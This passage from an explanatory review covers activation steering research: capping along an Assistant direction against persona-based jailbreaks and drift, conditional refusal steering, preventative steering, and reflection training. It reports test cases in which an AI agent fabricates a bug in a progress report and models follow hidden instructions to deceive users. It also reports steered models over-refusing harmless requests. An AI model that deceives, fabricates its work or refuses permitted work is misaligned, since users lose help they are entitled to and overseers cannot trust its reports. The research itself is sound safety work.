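The reading is now exactly at the floor, and the second number hasn't changed. If the activation had been (1.5, 2), h·v − τ would have been 0.3. The minimum of 0.3 and 0 is 0, so the rule would have left the activation alone. Constant steering by 0.7 would have corrected the first activation equally well, but it would have moved (1.5, 2) to (2.2, 2).

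The researchers chose τ using the same replies they had used to build the axis, which came from the default Assistant and from assigned characters. They tried floors at four percentiles of the readings, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving abilities. That floor was also close to the Assistant's average reading. If the Assistant's readings spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the floor, so capping would also alter many ordinary activations, though often only a little.

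Capping had to cover several neighbouring layers to be useful. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. With them, harmful replies to persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60 per cent in relative terms, so a model that had given harmful replies to 80 per cent of the attacks would still do so for about 32 per cent. The researchers chose these settings because they did best among many, and choosing this way tends to slightly overstate how well the chosen settings work.

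They checked the models' abilities on four benchmarks:

- IFEval, for following instructions
- MMLU Pro, for general knowledge
- GSM8k, for school maths
- EQ-Bench, for emotional intelligence

The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills. Capping did not reduce overall performance, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

The researchers also replayed their case studies with capping. Qwen still took on the role of the insider-trading broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. When the user insisted that Qwen was conscious, it hedged and no longer reinforced the user's beliefs. In two conversations with isolated users, Qwen and Llama still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. Llama also recognised signs of serious distress that it had missed without capping.

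The replays reused the user's original messages, some of which were reactions to the uncapped model. A real user might have reacted differently to the capped replies. The researchers say that reusing the messages didn't seriously disrupt the conversations. They don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible ones for a person at risk.

A floor can also protect things other than the Assistant. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses one to keep a steered model describing a concept in coherent English when it might otherwise start acting the concept out. The paper also uses the same floor as a penalty during training.

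### One direction that decides whether to use another

Capping uses a single direction both to detect a problem and to correct it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, separated the two jobs. A condition vector c picks out a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector v produces the desired response, such as refusing:

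h ← h + f·α·v, where f = 1 if cos(h, projection of h onto c) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise.

Suppose c = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), α = 2 and θ = 0.5. For h = (3, 4), the projection onto c is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with h is 3/5 = 0.6. This exceeds the threshold, so h becomes (3, 6). For h = (1, 4), the similarity is 1/√17, or about 0.24, so h stays the same. In practice, the method also applies a tanh function to the projection. A search finds the layer and threshold that best separate the two kinds of prompt, and sometimes the rule has to change h when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it.

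They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that they had not used to build the vectors. The table shows the refusal rates for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 44.9% | 90.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 33.1% | 86.2% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 64.0% | 83.3% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

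Adding the refusal vector unconditionally made the models refuse harmless requests as well. Adding it only when the condition was met raised their refusals of harmless requests by at most about five percentage points.

A developer can combine conditions so that a model refuses both hate speech and legal questions, for example. A developer can also reverse a condition so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others worked less well, apparently because they interfered with one another.

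According to the appendix of *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the method checks the condition only while the model computes the first token, then steers the whole reply or none of it. That suits a request that is harmful from the start, but it would miss a reply that begins normally and goes wrong halfway. Capping could still catch such a reply because it checks every token. The results also depend heavily on the settings, according to the appendix. Later methods vary the strength of the steering instead of turning it fully on or off. In *GAPS* (2026), the strength scales with the output of a trained probe.

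### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

The harmless requests in Lee and colleagues' test were ordinary, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so a condition that mostly detected alarming words would have passed. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) created a harder test in *PatchBench*. They took harmful requests that each model had answered and had another language model write 29 variations of each request. Nineteen kept the harmful aim, five were harmless but had the same structure, and five were harmless but reused the harmful words. For instance, if the original asked how to break into a bank's website, a harmless variation might ask how banks stop people from breaking in.

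They tried four steering methods, including constant refusal steering and the conditional version. The methods could suppress many of the harmful variations but still cause a serious problem on similar harmless ones, which the models refused when they should have answered. Scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, sometimes hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem in those cases.

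The same could be true of capping. The four benchmarks used to test it contain little that resembles the conversations in which models drift, except perhaps the emotional scenes in EQ-Bench. The harmless cases most similar to a harmful drift would be things like a sad conversation that the model handles well, or a villain's monologue for a novel.

### Preventative steering

When training causes an unwanted shift, a developer can intervene during training with preventative steering. The developer adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it the trait, and removes the vector after training. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, since the model gets a dose of "evil" to help it resist evil training data.

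Suppose a model must have a reading of 5 along the evil direction to fit the training data, and it starts at 0. Ordinary training raises the model's own reading to 5. If the developer instead adds 5 with a steering vector during training, the model already fits the data, so training doesn't change its own reading, which is still 0 after the vector is removed. If the developer adds 7, training has to lower the model's own reading to −2.

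*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found something like this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on evil data normally pushed activations at the measured layer further along the evil direction, but with preventative steering it pushed them back. Removing this part of the training signal weakened the defence but did not eliminate it, so the arithmetic above can't be the full explanation.

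Preventative steering worked well. After training on strongly evil replies, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without steering and 33.3 with steering applied during training. Steering with a random vector of the same length, or with the sycophancy vector, barely helped. Preventative steering could also reduce a trait the model already had. When an evil model was trained on more evil data, its final score was 61 points lower with preventative steering than without.

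Inoculation prompting, a related method, achieves much of this with words. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the training examples, and leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model replied in English, still in all capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prevented the evil trait about as well as steering did (31.6 against 33.3), but it did much less than steering to remove a trait the model already had.

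Both defences can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote the evil replies in capitals and checked whether the model still learned to write that way. The model wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals without a defence, but only 50.8 per cent with preventative steering at the usual strength. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

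### What preventative steering changes besides the trait

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested a more useful kind of learning by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training. New facts may encourage hallucination because the model can't easily distinguish an unfamiliar true statement from an invented one. The table shows how many of the facts the model got right.

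| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary training | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Ordinary training, then steering against hallucination during use | 37% |

They set both kinds of steering just strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level. At those strengths, preventative steering did much less harm than the other kind, but the model still lost about one in seven of the new facts. On data that would not have caused bad traits anyway, preventative steering did little harm to the model's MMLU score.

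However, MMLU doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) repeated preventative steering on three models and counted how often the models complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, strongest steering | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, strongest steering |
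|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination, which stayed at 70 per cent or above in every model. The most likely reason is that training on the hallucination data made the models refuse less, and steering prevented some of that loss. The hallucination vector may also overlap with whatever controls refusal. These changes were not visible in the general ability scores, as MMLU moved by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength varied.

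For sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance on HarmBench ended where it had started, but its compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a second safety test, rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise. The large falls on the hallucination data were improvements and are less likely to be noise.

Tang and colleagues' hallucination results look worse than those of Chen and Arditi, who returned the trait to its original level. But Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts, whereas Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on data meant to cause hallucination.

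### Training on reflections the model never gives

Unlike these methods, counterfactual reflection training needs neither a vector for the unwanted trait nor an instruction that describes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. The technique is based on the paper's claim that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If that is right, changing what the model would say about its situation if asked should change how it acts when nobody asks.

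The researchers tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

1. They let the model start on 10,000 tasks and cut each attempt off at a random turn. In some, the model had already done something wrong or was in a position to.
2. They added a question that interrupted the task, such as what the most honest thing to do next would be.
3. They gave the original model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
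4. They removed the principles and trained the model only on the words of the reflection.

They then tested the model without interrupting it. In the fabrication test, the model took over from an agent that had planted a software bug after failing to find one, and had to write a short progress report. A grader scored each report from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. In the deception test, a system prompt gave the model a job, such as medical consultant, and a hidden instruction to mislead people. A user then asked an innocent question. A score of 0 meant the model refused and told the user, and 1 meant it promoted the hidden aim.

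The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. The training examples contained only reflections, with no demonstrations of honest progress reports.

The J-lens suggests how this might work. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in its output while the model read the test prompts. In both versions of the model, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

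| Test | Directions removed? | Before reflection training | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabrication | Yes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deception | No | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deception | Yes | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the fabrication test, removing these directions undid nearly all of the trained model's gain but did not change the original model's score. This is good evidence that the improvement depends on them. Removing 176 unrelated words from the trained model would be a useful control, since training might have made the model more fragile in general.

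The evidence from the deception test is weaker. Removing the directions raised the trained model's score by 0.18, over half of the 0.33 by which training had lowered it. But it also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10, so part of the rise had nothing to do with the training. With the directions removed, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the untrained one, so most of the improvement on this test must have come from something other than the directions.

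Reflection training could also make a model too willing to reveal hidden information. In the deception test, a good reply reveals an instruction that the model is supposed to hide under its system prompt. If the model behaved the same way in games, it might host a murder mystery and name the murderer when a player asked an innocent question.

### Adding several vectors, and vectors nobody can build

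A developer will probably want to prevent more than one kind of shift, but steering vectors interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, at the highest strength they used.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both traits appeared | 64 |
| One trait dominated | 67 |
| Both traits weakened sharply | 40 |

In all 40 pairs that failed completely, the model showed neither trait strongly without steering. This may be reassuring for steering towards the Assistant, which is the model's default, but nobody has tested capping as part of a pair.

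Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, attribute the interference to the fact that researchers derive each vector from an unsteered model. Once the first vector has shifted the activations, they differ from those used to derive the second, which may no longer point towards its trait. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues instead derive each new vector partly from activations that the earlier ones have already shifted. In Llama-3-8B, this let them steer several personality traits together, whereas independently built vectors soon made the text incoherent.

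Vectors at right angles can still interfere with each other, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed with refusal directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites further examples, along with other work in which the similarity of two vectors poorly predicted the outcome.

Some traits are also hard to build a vector for in the usual way. A vector for evil requires examples of evil replies, but gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused to write any. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a version of the model that someone else had trained to be amoral. Applying it to the original model raised that model's evil score to a peak of about 62 out of 100. The remaining refusals came partway through the model's written reasoning, after it detected where that reasoning was heading. To build a vector for protecting a very safe model, a developer may therefore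 first need a less safe version of that model.

### Good characters that become unsafe under steering

Steering a model towards a good character may be harmful. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 personalities, by prompting and by steering, and measured how often the models replied unsafely to harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe replies, prompted personalities | Unsafe replies, steered personalities |
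|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

In Llama, a highly conscientious and agreeable personality was among the safest when induced by a prompt but the most dangerous when induced by steering, which produced unsafe replies to 81.8 per cent of the requests. Those replies were coherent and on topic, so the model had not broken down. Llama's direction for conscientiousness points partly away from its direction for refusing, which would explain some of the effect.

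To test whether the steering was just stronger than the prompting, Li and colleagues matched the two for how strongly the personality showed in replies to harmless requests. The steered version still gave unsafe replies 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for the prompted version.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) likewise warns that steering for a harmless purpose can erode a model's safety. But the effect depends on the direction. Steering towards the Assistant made models safer, perhaps because the Assistant's average replies include refusals and care around harmful topics, which a direction for conscientiousness alone may leave out. Safety tests of a prompted character are weak evidence of how safe the steered one is, so a developer would have to test both.

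### Would a prompt do as well?

The simplest way to change a model's mode is to prompt it. On a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built for two small Gemma 2 models, prompting steered the models better than every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Kurzeja and a coauthor trained steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 that raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10 per cent. They abandoned the project because the vectors no longer beat improved prompts on an updated version of the model.

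Lee and colleagues disagree, arguing that a prompt gives only weak control. When they tested restricting a model to one subject, conditional steering beat prompting in most categories. All of these models are old by now, and newer ones probably follow instructions better, which favours prompting for ordinary control. Prompting is less promising against drift and persona-based attacks, because there the conversation itself overrides the model's usual instructions, whereas a cap doesn't depend on the model continuing to follow them.

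### Role-play that users want

Users sometimes want a model to leave its Assistant persona. Requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models furthest along the Assistant Axis, so capping would act on an honest request for a rough, ironic narrator as well as on an attack. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, which suggests that capping doesn't block all characters, but it could still make the model play them less well. None of the four benchmarks tests role-play or fiction, so a capped model could pass all of them even if every character it played sounded like the Assistant.

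Switching the cap off whenever the user asks for a character would remove the protection where the researchers measured its benefit, because persona-based attacks are also requests for a character. A better condition would combine the request for a role with some sign of harm, as conditional steering combines conditions. Developers would need to test it on pairs of similar requests, such as one for a villain who threatens the hero and one for a villain who gives the reader working instructions for a crime.

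In other settings, the mode to protect is an assigned role. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) uses steering to try to stop agents in a team from doing one another's jobs. In the layers it examined, the activations of agents that kept to their roles differed from those of agents that overstepped them. A coding agent assigned to review code could need steering away from rewriting it, which the ordinary Assistant might do to be helpful.
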